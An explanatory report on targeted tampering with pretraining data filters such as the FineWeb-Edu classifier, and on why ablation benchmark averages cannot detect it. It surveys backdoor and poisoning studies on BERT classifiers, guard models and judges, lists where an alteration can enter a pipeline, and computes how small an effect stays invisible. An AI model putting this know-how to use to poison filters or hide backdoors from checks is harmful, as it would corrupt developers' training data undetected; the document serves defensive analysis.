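# Why average benchmark scores miss targeted tampering with data filters

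## Data filters and what it means to tamper with one

Large language models learn from text, much of it from the public web. Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of websites since 2007. The snapshots contain plenty of useful prose, but also menus, advertising, gibberish and many copies of the same page. Developers sort the pages with software because there are billions of them, too many for people to read. A *corpus* is the collection of documents from which a model's training data comes, and a *data filter* is a rule or model that determines which of those documents to keep for training and which to discard.

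Many developers use filters that somebody else built and published, which creates a security problem. Someone could alter a filter to drop or let in one narrow class of documents and treat everything else as before. A model trained on the resulting data might differ on that subject from a model trained with the original filter, yet get the same average scores on the tests that developers use to check their data.

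### From web page to training set

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents a web pipeline built at Hugging Face from end to end. The team started with 96 Common Crawl snapshots, extracted the text from each page's HTML, removed addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, and kept the pages that a language-identification model scored at 0.65 or higher for English. Rules about quality and repetition then left about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot reduced this to 20 trillion, and a last set of rules, one of which drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, reduced it to 15 trillion.

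Most of these rules have the same form. The software computes a number for each document, called its *score*, and discards the document if the score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off, called the *threshold*. If the rule is about punctuation, anyone can read the code and work out what it will do to a given page. This is no longer true when a neural network computes the score, as in FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset that the same team built from FineWeb.

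Penedo and colleagues wanted pages with educational value. Having a large language model rate all 15 trillion tokens would have cost far too much, so they trained a small model to imitate a large one. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 460,000 randomly chosen pages from 0 to 5, adding up points criterion by criterion. They prompted it to look for grade-school and middle-school knowledge, because otherwise it tended to favour highly technical pages such as paper abstracts. They then froze an existing text-embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers, and fitted a single linear layer on top to predict Llama's rating. The embedding model belongs to the BERT family of small networks, which read text but do not write it. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reports that it has 110 million parameters and a window of 512 tokens.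 If the software cuts long pages off at that window, as the published example code does, the text after the cutoff does not affect the score.

The small model outputs a decimal number, which the software rounds to a whole number from 0 to 5. It keeps pages that round to 3 or above, so a page with a raw output of 2.6 is kept and one with 2.4 is discarded. Penedo and colleagues tried several thresholds and chose 3 as the best trade-off between performance on knowledge-heavy tests and on other tests. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of GPU time, and the filter kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

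The *keep rate* is the share of documents that a filter keeps, either overall or within one class. For this classifier it is a little under 10%, though the exact figure depends on what one counts. By tokens it is 8.7%. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), a study of filtering for medical text, reports 8% at a threshold of 3 and 36% at a threshold of 2. The model card for Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* includes a test on 46,867 pages not used in its training. The classifier scored 3,513 of them (7.5%) at 3 or above, while Llama's ratings would have kept 4,339.

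By the counts in the card's table of predictions, only 2,679 pages appear in both of those sets. The small model kept 834 pages that Llama would have dropped and dropped 1,660 that Llama would have kept, so the two disagree on about 5% of all pages. The card gives an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 82%. That seems to be an average over the kept and the dropped pages; for the kept pages alone, the same counts give about 68%. This disagreement isn't alarming, since the ratings are noisy and the resulting dataset works well. But even a filter that nobody has tampered with makes many mistakes, which can make a deliberate change harder to notice.

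Unaltered filters also favour some subjects over others. Penedo and colleagues compared 50,000 pages from before the educational filter with 50,000 from after it, and found that the filter heavily favoured topics such as education and history and reduced the share of business, law, entertainment and travel. So a low keep rate for some class does not by itself point to tampering. It has to be compared with the rate an unaltered filter would give.

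### Who publishes these filters and who reuses them

Hugging Face released the classifier under a permissive licence, and it is now widely used. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz call this kind of filtering a cornerstone of prominent datasets such as FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Nemotron-CC, and of models including Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3. Security depends on how much of the published file each user reuses.

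Some run the classifier file itself. NVIDIA's data-curation toolkit includes a module, *nemo_curator.stages.text.classifiers.fineweb_edu*, that fetches the classifier from Hugging Face by name and runs it as a ready-made processing stage. The module also offers two NVIDIA variants trained on ratings from other large models. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on training small models cheaply, describes running the FineWeb-Edu classifier over another web dataset and keeping pages that scored above 2.75 in one stage of training and above 3.2 in the next.

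Others don't run the classifier themselves but train on text it selected. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists FineWeb-Edu among its sources, so it inherits the filtering Hugging Face did when it built that dataset. Altering the classifier file would affect such a model only if it happened before the dataset was built.

Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, used published filters to train a new one. They translated about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, and trained a model to predict those scores from the original text. The model learned the English classifiers' criteria even for languages missing from its training data, and the team has published its weights. It is much less clear whether the model would also learn a narrow alteration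 to one of the English classifiers. The translated pages were a random 0.1% of the available text, so a class of 20,000 pages would contribute about 20.

A fourth group copies the method and trains its own filter. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, did this for a family of Japanese models to avoid the terms of the Llama licence. They had the open model Qwen3-32B rate the same 450,000 pages with the same prompt, trained a new classifier, and ran it over all 24.5 billion documents in FineWeb. That took about a day and a half on 128 GPUs. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes an in-house scorer on the same 0-to-5 scale, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) presents public classifiers for German, and Hugging Face's *FinePDFs-Edu* extends the approach to PDF documents in 69 languages. A team that rebuilds the filter is not affected by changes to Hugging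 Face's file, but it still has to trust its own ratings, training code and storage.

### Targeted tampering

*Targeted tampering* is a deliberate change to a filter that alters its decisions on a narrow set of documents, the *target class*, and on hardly any others. The target class might be the documents on one topic, the documents from one source, or a *marked class*, whose members share an added feature such as a rare string. Tampering in the dropping direction makes the filter discard documents it would otherwise have kept, so the model learns less about what they cover. Tampering in the admitting direction makes the filter keep documents it would otherwise have discarded, so the model learns from text the developer meant to exclude.

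Both directions have counterparts in older work on spam filters. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), a taxonomy from Berkeley, separates *integrity* attacks, which get hostile input past a filter, from *availability* attacks, which make it block legitimate input. Admitting corresponds to an integrity attack and dropping to an availability attack. The taxonomy also places attacks on a spectrum from *targeted*, such as mis-training a spam filter to block one particular message, to *indiscriminate*, such as mis-training it to block normal email across the board. Tampering aimed at a class of some thousands of documents in a corpus of billions is close to the targeted end.

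Their taxonomy also separates attacks that influence what the filter learns from those that only exploit its existing weaknesses. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz give an example of the second kind. They had a language model reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information, and scored both versions. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 or 7% of the pages (the paper's body and its abstract differ) crossed the threshold from below. The filter stayed the same throughout, whereas tampering changes the filter itself and doesn't require any change to the documents.

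Whether ordinary quality checks will catch an attack depends on how specific the attack is. One such check, an *ablation run*, trains two models that differ in only one choice, here the filter, and compares their benchmark scores. Penedo and colleagues used ablation runs throughout the construction of FineWeb, with models of 1.71 billion parameters. A *benchmark average* combines a model's results on many test questions or tasks into one score. Theirs covered eight public tests, including MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects, and ARC, which tests school science.

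Comparing average benchmark scores is a good way to detect indiscriminate damage to a filter. When Penedo and colleagues trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu instead of unfiltered FineWeb, the MMLU score rose from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57%. If an attacker broke the classifier so badly that it kept pages at random, the developer would lose those gains, and an 11-point drop on ARC is hard to overlook. If the attacker changed the filter's behaviour only on one small class of pages, the developer would keep all of those gains.

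### A threat model assembled from demonstrated parts

A search of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no public case of a data filter altered in this way. The search did not cover news reports, and a company that found such an alteration might well not disclose it, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens. The closest known incident involved planted training data rather than an altered filter. According to Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" planted malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek then trained its R1 model on that text, which let users get around the model's safety guardrails.

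Banerjee and Aarne also come closest to describing the threat. They warn of "algorithm swap attacks", in which someone replaces a legitimate filter with a less accurate one, and "algorithm degradation attacks", in which someone interferes with the filter's development to make it unreliable. Both descriptions involve a filter that performs worse overall. Targeted tampering is more dangerous in one respect, because the filter can stay as accurate as before on nearly everything.

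Researchers have demonstrated several of the necessary parts separately. For tampering that admits harmful text, the key result is that a model can learn a hidden behaviour from very little of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters misbehave when a trigger appears and act normally otherwise. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how an untampered filter affects such an attacker. At about 1,150 tokens each, 250 documents contain roughly 287,000 tokens. If the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to put out a thousand times as much, 287 million tokens, for the same amount to get through. If someone has altered the filter to admit that kind of text, the attacker no longer needs the thousandfold increase.

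*Winter Soldier* (2025) gives an example of what an untampered filter can stop. The researchers planted a hidden behaviour in a model through crafted training text, and an NVIDIA quality classifier rated every crafted document as low quality. They had not tried to disguise the documents, so this was an easy case, but in it a developer would have needed no other defence. How much injected text gets through real pipelines is an open question. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies it with a method for tracking third-party content through crawling, extraction and filtering.

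*Deep Ignorance* (2025) shows that dropping harmful material from the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model suppresses the related capability. The suppression was robust in tests with up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to undo it. The researchers filtered the data openly and as a safety measure, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the motive. A filter that secretly dropped a useful subject should have a similar effect, provided the subject appears in few other places.

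### A running example

Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents and an honest filter keeps 10% of them, or 1 billion. These are ordinary numbers. Liu and colleagues scored more than 20 billion documents, and Sabolčec and colleagues kept the top 10% in each language.

Suppose a target class contains 20,000 documents, such as the pages that explain one obscure piece of software. The honest filter keeps half of them. That is well above the web average, but specialised text often scores higher than average. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, more than half the words in a medical subset of French web text scored 3 or above on a scorer adapted to medicine. The altered filter keeps none of the 20,000 and makes the same decision as the honest one on every other document.

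| | Honest filter | Altered filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents kept, whole corpus | 1,000,000,000 | 999,990,000 |
| Keep rate, whole corpus | 10% | 9.9999% |
| Documents kept, target class | 10,000 | 0 |
| Keep rate, target class | 50% | 0% |

The overall keep rate changes by the class's share of the corpus times the change in the class's own keep rate. The class makes up 20,000 of the 10 billion documents, a share of 0.000002, and its keep rate falls by 0.5, so the overall rate falls by 0.000001, or 0.0001 percentage points. The training set loses one document in every 100,000, and a developer who logs the keep rate to two decimal places sees 10.00% before and after.

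Tampering that admits documents can leave an even fainter trace. If the altered filter keeps 250 poisoned documents that the untampered one would have dropped, and changes nothing else, the overall keep rate rises from 10% to 10.0000025%.

The usual accuracy test for the filter is no better at detecting the change. If the 46,867 held-out pages on Hugging Face's model card were a random sample of this corpus, they would contain on average 0.09 pages from the target class. The altered filter changes its decision on only half of the class, so there is about a 95% chance that the altered and unaltered filters would make the same decision on every test page and get the same F1 score.

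## How a filter can be altered for one class of documents

The altered filter in the running example discards every page about one piece of software and agrees with the unaltered filter on everything else. A neural classifier can easily learn to do this because its training fixes its behaviour only where there are training examples, and it usually has capacity left over after learning its main task.

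### Sparse examples and spare capacity

A random sample of the example corpus as large as the FineWeb-Edu classifier's training set would contain an average of 0.92 pages from the 20,000 software pages, and about 40% of such samples would contain none. The classifier therefore scores these pages by extrapolating from pages about other subjects. This usually works well enough, since a manual for an obscure program looks much like a manual for a popular one. But an error confined to this class would add almost nothing to the classifier's training loss.

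Untampered filters already make errors of this kind. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a quality classifier that learned to score shorter texts higher because of the dataset its developers had used as their example of good text. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes a narrower case. The team mixed 35 benchmark documents into 99,965 web pages and ranked them all with four published classifiers. The DCLM classifier ranked benchmark text so high that keeping only the top 5% of pages would make that text about 20 times as common in the training data, the largest increase a 5% cut can produce.

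A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that makes a classifier give an attacker's chosen answer whenever the input has some feature. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) formalizes the idea of spare capacity as the memorization capacity of a family of classifiers. This is roughly the number of extra sets of inputs, irrelevant to the real task, that a classifier in the family can memorize on top of the correct rule. If this capacity is zero for the inputs an attacker can create, no backdoor attack through poisoned data can succeed. If it is above zero, some attack exists, and a capacity of *k* allows *k* attacks at once.

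*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates exactly, for a small case, how much ordinary accuracy a classifier loses when it learns an extra rule. The classifier is a single artificial neuron trained to separate two clouds of random points after an attacker has added a mark to a fraction π of one cloud and changed the labels of those points. The loss of ordinary accuracy is proportional to π², so at a poisoned share of 1% it is about 0.0001 times a constant. The poisoned points shift the boundary by an amount proportional to π, but this shift helps one ordinary class as much as it hurts the other, so the two effects cancel in the average.

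They also calculated how much stronger the mark must be when there are fewer poisoned examples. With one-hundredth as many, the mark must be 10 times as strong for a linear classifier on fixed features, but only about 3.2 times as strong for a network that adapts its features during training. Experiments on synthetic data and three sets of small images showed the same gap.

The FineWeb-Edu classifier is closer to the linear case because it trains only one layer on top of a frozen embedding model. That layer can treat a class of documents differently only to the extent that the embedding already separates the class from other documents. An attack through poisoned ratings is therefore probably harder here than in a network trained end to end, though nobody seems to have tested this on a data filter. A good text embedding does separate many topics, so the attack may still work for those.

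### Natural classes and marked classes

Documents in a *natural* target class, such as the software pages, share a topic, source or viewpoint, and they exist whether or not anyone tampers with the filter. Those in a marked class may share only the mark.

A developer who suspects tampering against a natural class can collect real documents from that class and check how the filter treats them. *Fragile Giants* (2024) describes attacks of this sort as aimed at a whole distribution of inputs rather than isolated points, so the change should also show up on documents the attacker never saw. The hard part is thinking of the right class. If the class is marked, documents on the right subject expose the tampering only when they carry the mark, and the attacker can choose a mark that ordinary test sets never contain. The developer then has to search for features that change the filter's decision.

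The *semantic backdoor* lies between these two. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) use the term in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* for models in which "some classes can be activated by certain natural, but out-of-distribution inputs". "Classes" here means the classifier's output labels. The attacker adds examples to the clean training data and gives them all one chosen label. These examples come from a distribution the attacker chooses, which has little or no overlap with the ordinary data because overlap would lower performance on the real task. Berta and colleagues worked with image classifiers, and one example, from work they cite, is a model that responds specially to green cars. Because there is no added pattern to find, their detector compares the suspect model with models trained under trusted conditions.

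A data filter doesn't fit this definition perfectly. It has to score the whole web, so a page about obscure software is one of its ordinary inputs. But such pages are nearly absent from the filter's training examples, so a change in how it scores them is about as easy to hide as a change on inputs it would not ordinarily receive.

### Evidence from text classifiers

The two most relevant early studies date from 2020. Both used BERT, which is an old language model but still belongs to the same family as many of today's data filters.

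Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, altered the weights of a pretrained BERT model, which a user would then download and train further on a task of their own. The aim was for the finished classifier to call a text positive, non-toxic or non-spam whenever it contained one of five rare letter strings. The researchers measured a flip rate: of the texts that really were negative, toxic or spam, the share that the classifier put in the wrong category once they had added the strings. These are the results for their strongest method when they knew the user's training data:

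| Classifier | Ordinary score, clean | Ordinary score, altered | Flip rate, clean | Flip rate, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment (accuracy) | 92.9 | 92.3 | 4.2% | 100% |
| Toxicity (F1) | 80.2 | 79.3 | 7.3% | 100% |
| Spam (F1) | 99.0 | 98.8 | 0.4% | 57.8% |

The spam classifier was the hardest to alter without being noticed. A cruder method flipped 97% of the spam but lowered the F1 score to 41, which any test would catch. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the spam in their dataset carries such strong signals, like get-rich-quick schemes, that a few added strings can't easily outweigh them. Without the user's data, their method still flipped at least 96% of the sentiment and toxicity examples, but on spam the F1 score fell to 69. The user's training could also weaken the alteration. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the sentiment flip rate dropped to 63%,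 though the toxicity flip rate stayed at 100%.

Another test used the names of five technology companies as marks. The flip rate was again 100%, with an accuracy of 92%. The distinction between marked and natural classes is less clear here, because reviews that mention a particular company also occur naturally.

Kurita and colleagues also proposed searching for marks by adding each word in the vocabulary to sample texts and plotting the flip rate against the word's frequency. The planted strings stood out clearly in the sentiment and toxicity classifiers and less clearly in the spam classifier, where the attack was weaker. Marks made of several words would need a better search.

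Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied natural classes. Their attacker can only add mislabelled examples to the training set, and cannot modify the model or the texts it later reads. One experiment used BERT to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers divided the reviews into 100 groups by similarity and attacked some of the groups one at a time, adding up to two mislabelled reviews for each genuine one in the group.

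The clean classifier was 91.3% accurate. After the strongest attack, accuracy fell by 50.6 points on the worst-hit group and by an average of 30.3 points across the five worst-hit groups. Accuracy on reviews outside the attacked group never fell by more than 0.99 points. Each group held about 1% of the reviews, so even the worst case would lower overall accuracy by about 1.5 points. Many other groups were much harder to damage. With half as many mislabelled reviews, the worst group lost 20.4 points.

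The same kind of attack did more damage to larger models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it lowered accuracy on the five worst-affected groups by an average of 33 points in a small network and 62 points in a large one, although the large network was more accurate on clean data. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models form more boundaries specific to one group, which fits the spare-capacity argument.

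They also proved that when a learner makes its decisions group by group, as nearest-neighbour methods do, no automatic defence of the kind they consider can rule the attack out. For such a learner, the number of bad examples an attacker needs depends on the size of the group, not the size of the whole dataset. The theorem may not cover a given neural network, and a person who knows which groups to include can get around it by assembling a well-labelled validation set that contains them.

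More recent work covers language models that act as classifiers or judges. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered a tenth of the training data of a small guard model, which labels text as safe or unsafe. Its ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 92.72% to 92.74%, but the share of marked unsafe inputs that it passed as safe rose from 45.0% to 82.9%. They also altered a BERT model that ranks search results. It then put the marked document first for 96.9% of queries, up from 0.7%, while a standard measure of ranking quality fell from 0.226 to 0.205.

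The same study is less conclusive about models that grade other models' answers. Their agreement with a reference grader fell by 2.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.8, on a test of only 80 prompts. These results are too noisy to establish whether ordinary grading was unaffected.

Two newer studies concern natural classes. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes language models trained to sort security alerts. After training on altered data, two models labeled every malicious alert about one chosen user benign, while the clean versions did so for 20% and 71% of them. Both altered models scored 82.7% on ordinary alerts, compared with 86% for one clean version, a gap someone might overlook, and 96% for the other. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) made a guard classifier reject an average of 77.8% of harmless questions in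 chosen subjects such as law or econometrics, compared with 4.7% in other subjects.

None of these teams altered a filter for pretraining data. Spam, toxicity and guard classifiers come closest, since they also read a text and decide whether to let it through. The experiments suggest that tampering is easier to hide when it targets a marked class, because ordinary accuracy often changes by less than a percentage point. Targeting a natural class reduces ordinary accuracy more, but the groups in these experiments were far larger, relative to the data, than a few thousand pages on the web.

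### Where a change can enter

A filter learns from rated pages, so anyone who controls the model that rates them, or the stored ratings, can influence the filter. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) examines an earlier attack on image classifiers that changes only the labels of the training images. Changing 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 made the classifier mislabel 99.7% of marked images and lowered its accuracy by about three points. With a different mark, the paper's repetition of the attack succeeded on only 32.4% of marked images, compared with 99.9% in the original study. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) contrasts plain label flipping, which visibly lowers accuracy, with marked examples, which lowered the accuracy of small image classifiers by at most 3.3 points even when they made up 20% of the data.

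Changing existing ratings would achieve little for a natural class as small as the software pages, because a random sample contains about one such page. An attacker would have to add pages, and a developer who has kept a record of the original sample can spot the additions. The developer can also check the ratings themselves, but should not rely on a model trained on them. Dey and Islam tested whether each image's label agreed with those of similar images. The test was barely better than chance when they used the poisoned model to measure similarity, scoring 0.546 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.967 when they used a public image model that had not been trained on the labels.

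Altering a filter's weights doesn't change the size or format of the file. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, shows whether a download matches what the publisher released. As Kurita and colleagues point out, it gives no protection if the publisher's own copy is altered. A team that trains its own classifier on a published embedding model still depends on that model's weights. If the team freezes the embedding, further training won't weaken an alteration, though the attacker would have to anticipate how the new layer will use the embedding.

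When a language model rates documents, its prompt is part of the filter. Even an honest change of wording can shift the scores of a whole class, as Penedo and colleagues' instruction about school-level knowledge did for technical pages. A prompt can also work together with altered weights. In experiments by Tong and colleagues, a mark in the grading rubric rather than the answer under review still produced the top grade 67.5% of the time.

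Altering a list of blocked words or addresses requires no spare capacity. Somebody adds a line, and the pipeline drops every page that matches it. The new line is easy to read, but it may be one of many thousands. A blocked word also removes pages outside the target class that mention it.

Changing only the classifier's threshold affects every subject and shows up in the overall keep rate. The change becomes targeted only if the code around the classifier treats some documents differently. The classifier file then stays as published, so every accuracy test run on that file gives correct results and doesn't reveal the change.

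| Place | What differs on disk | Does ordinary accuracy change? | What could notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training labels | Some ratings, or added pages, and then all the trained weights | From nothing measurable to a few points | Re-rating with an independent model; probes; a reference filter |
| Weights | Numbers inside the model file | Often by less than a point for a marked class | Checksum against a trusted copy; probes; a reference filter; score distribution, if the class is large enough |
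| Prompt | A few words of text | Little, if the exception is narrow | Comparison with earlier versions; probes; a reference filter |
| Keyword list | One or more lines | Not for the classifier | Comparison with earlier versions; probes run through the whole pipeline |
| Threshold | One number | Yes, in all subjects | The overall keep rate |
| Surrounding code | A few lines of code | Not for the classifier | Code review; probes run through the whole pipeline; recomputing decisions from stored scores |

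Changes to the keyword list, the threshold or the surrounding code do not affect the classifier's scores, only how the filter uses them. A developer who tests the classifier by itself, or looks only at the distribution of its scores, will miss these changes. To catch them, the developer has to trace documents from the raw corpus to the finished training set and check whether each decision to keep or remove a document matches its score.

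## What a training ablation measures and the smallest effect it can detect

Developers usually judge a data filter by ablation runs, not by tracing its individual decisions. They filter the same corpus in two ways, train a model of the same design and size on the same number of tokens from each version, and calculate the difference between the two models' average scores on the same benchmark questions. Because a stricter filter leaves less text, they draw a random sample of equal size from each version.

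### Published practice

For most of their filtering ablations, Penedo and colleagues trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on about 28 billion tokens, roughly the amount that scaling studies recommend for that size. They reserved the 350-billion-token runs to confirm larger steps. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained two models on each version of the data, with different random samples and starting weights, and compared the averages. They trained over 70 models in total, using about 80,000 GPU hours.

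They chose benchmarks whose scores varied little between random samples of the same data, rose steadily during training, and were higher than guessing would give. They also cut the large benchmarks to 1,000 questions each. These choices are sensible for comparing filters, but they would probably rule out a set of questions about one obscure piece of software, because a model this small would be guessing.

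One series of these runs tested 16 candidate rules. The rules removed between 0.8% and 57% of the tokens, yet the resulting models all scored between 42.0% and 42.9% on average. The rule that removed 57% and one that removed 3.7% both gave 42.58%. Requiring an average of at least 5, 7 or 9 words per line gave 42.39%, 42.56% and 42.27%. A minimum of 7 may be the best of the three, but differences this small could also be noise.

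Later projects follow the same pattern. The DCLM developers turned this kind of comparison into a public testbed, with a fixed corpus of 240 trillion tokens, standard training recipes, models from 412 million to 7 billion parameters, and 53 tests. *Gaperon* compares four models of 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 50 billion tokens from a different dataset: an unfiltered web corpus, the documents in that corpus that the Gaperon classifier rated high, the top 10% of documents by score, and FineWeb-Edu. The last two gave the best averages over five English tests, and the Gaperon team used both for its main models. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) reports ablations with a 1-billion-parameter model on 70 and 119 billion tokens. Models trained on filtered data matched the baseline's MMLU score with as little as 15% of the training tokens.

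These experiments compare a filter with no filter or with a different filter, and an altered filter would pass such a test as easily as an unaltered one. Suppose instead that the developer has both the unaltered and altered filters from the running example and compares them directly.

### How an average dilutes a local change

Suppose a benchmark has *N* questions, and *m* of them depend on the target class, meaning that a model answers them better if it has trained on documents from that class. On the other *N* − *m* questions the two models have the same expected score. These questions cancel when the developer subtracts one average from the other, but they still count in the denominator. So:

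change in the average = (*m* / *N*) × (average change on the *m* questions)

In a hypothetical benchmark of 10,000 four-choice questions, the honest model answers 60% correctly, and five of the questions are about the obscure software. A model trained without the software pages can only guess on those five, so its expected accuracy on them falls from 60% to 25%. The expected number of correct answers therefore drops by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, which lowers the average score by 0.0175 percentage points.

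The average could move by at most 0.05 points, which would happen if the honest model answered all five dependent questions correctly and the altered model answered none.

Assuming a fall of 35 points is optimistic for the developer. If pages average 1,000 tokens, the honest filter's output of 1 billion pages contains about a trillion tokens, and a 28-billion-token ablation uses 2.8% of it. The honest model would train on about 280 of the 10,000 software pages that the filter kept. It may well learn too little from them to answer the five questions, in which case the altered model would score no lower.

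If the developer averages several benchmark scores instead of pooling the questions, a question in a short benchmark counts for more. If one of eight benchmarks had 1,000 questions and five of them were dependent, the average would move by 0.022 points, which is slightly more than with pooling but no easier to detect in practice.

For a marked class, *m* is usually zero. A model with a planted behaviour acts normally until the mark appears, so if no benchmark question contains the mark, the expected average does not change. Adding more questions without the mark would not help detect the behaviour.

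### The standard error of the difference

Benchmark questions are a sample of possible questions, so a score would vary with a different sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas for this variation. The score of a model with accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 60% accuracy on 10,000 questions, that is 0.49 points. If the two models answer separate sets of questions, their squared standard errors add, and the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.69 points.

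An error of 0.69 points is about 40 times as large as the 0.0175-point drop the developer is looking for, so the altered model would score higher than the unaltered one in about 49% of comparisons.

How many questions would make the change visible? Researchers usually plan for a test at the 5% level, which reports a difference in 5% of cases where none exists, and for 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist. For these settings the true difference must be 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the power). Solving for the number of questions gives:

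*n* = 2.8² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / (change)²

With *p* = 0.6 and a change of 0.000175, *n* is about 120 million independent questions for each model, while the benchmark in the example has 10,000.

The same formula gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest change that a test of a given size would detect with the chosen power. For 10,000 questions it is 1.9 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) cautions that a test can still detect a smaller change, but misses it more often. For the software pages, the chance of a significant result is 5.01%, compared with 5% if nobody had altered the filter.

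### Testing both models on the same questions

In a real ablation both models answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. If a question is hard for both models, its difficulty cancels out of the difference. Miller therefore recommends computing the standard error from the question-by-question differences. With right-or-wrong scores, the required number of questions is proportional to one minus the correlation between the two models' scores, so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 120 million to about 60 million.

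Another way to do the calculation is to count the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. McNemar's test, the standard test for this situation, uses only these, because questions that both models get right or both get wrong give no information about which is better. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows by simulation how its power grows with the number of questions, the size of the difference and the rate of agreement between the models. The required number becomes:

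*n* = 2.8² × (share of questions where exactly one model is right) / (change)²

If the two models disagree on 10% of the questions, with one right and the other wrong, the developer needs about 26 million questions. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, a study of systems that answer questions about videos, that share was as low as 2.5% in some comparisons. At 2.5%, the developer would still need about 6.4 million questions, 640 times the size of the benchmark.

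The benchmark would be too small even if the models agreed on everything except the five software questions. With so few disagreements, the developer would use the exact version of McNemar's test, which calculates how often fair coin flips would produce a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. If the honest model got all five right and the altered model got all five wrong, the two-sided p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which is above the 5% significance threshold.

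### Noise that the formula leaves out

The calculation so far assumes that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages, and a model tends to get these related questions right or wrong together. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error 1.1 times as large on one reading test, 1.9 times as large on a multilingual maths test and 3 times as large on another reading test. When the standard error is three times as large, detecting the same effect takes about nine times as many questions.

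Training adds its own noise, because two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. The *seed* is a number that initializes the random-number generator, which determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it reads the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured this noise in small models by varying the starting weights, the data order, or both, with five runs in each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both varied, and nearly as large when only the weights (0.0076) or only the order (0.0072) varied.

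Using the same seed for both runs would probably not remove the noise. The altered filter drops one page in every 100,000 that the honest filter keeps, so the two models would soon be training on slightly different text. The runs would then probably drift apart about as much as runs with different seeds, though this is an inference from the loss figures and the researchers did not test it.

The noise in benchmark scores depends on what one averages. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, changing the starting weights or data order can shift accuracy by 2 to 4%, and that gains of around 2% at this scale often come from chance. Averages over many tasks are steadier. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds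 of a 3-billion-parameter model, a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. But the effect of the study's training method on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, depending on the seed.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports an even smaller figure. The researchers trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model to 90% of the planned 160 billion tokens, then finished the training three times with different data. The average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, while scores on one commonsense test ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. Since the three models shared the first 90% of their training, models trained separately from the start would presumably differ more.

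Fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, can be noisier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that on a 1,000-question test, scores varied between fine-tuning runs by about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They found that training was mostly very consistent, with some outliers. A developer who trains one model per filter cannot tell whether an odd score comes from the filter or from an outlier run.

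The prompt format, meaning the wording and layout of the questions, also affects scores. Using the same format for both models keeps the comparison fair, but the gap between them might differ in another format, and the standard error does not include this variation.

### Why a bigger ablation helps little

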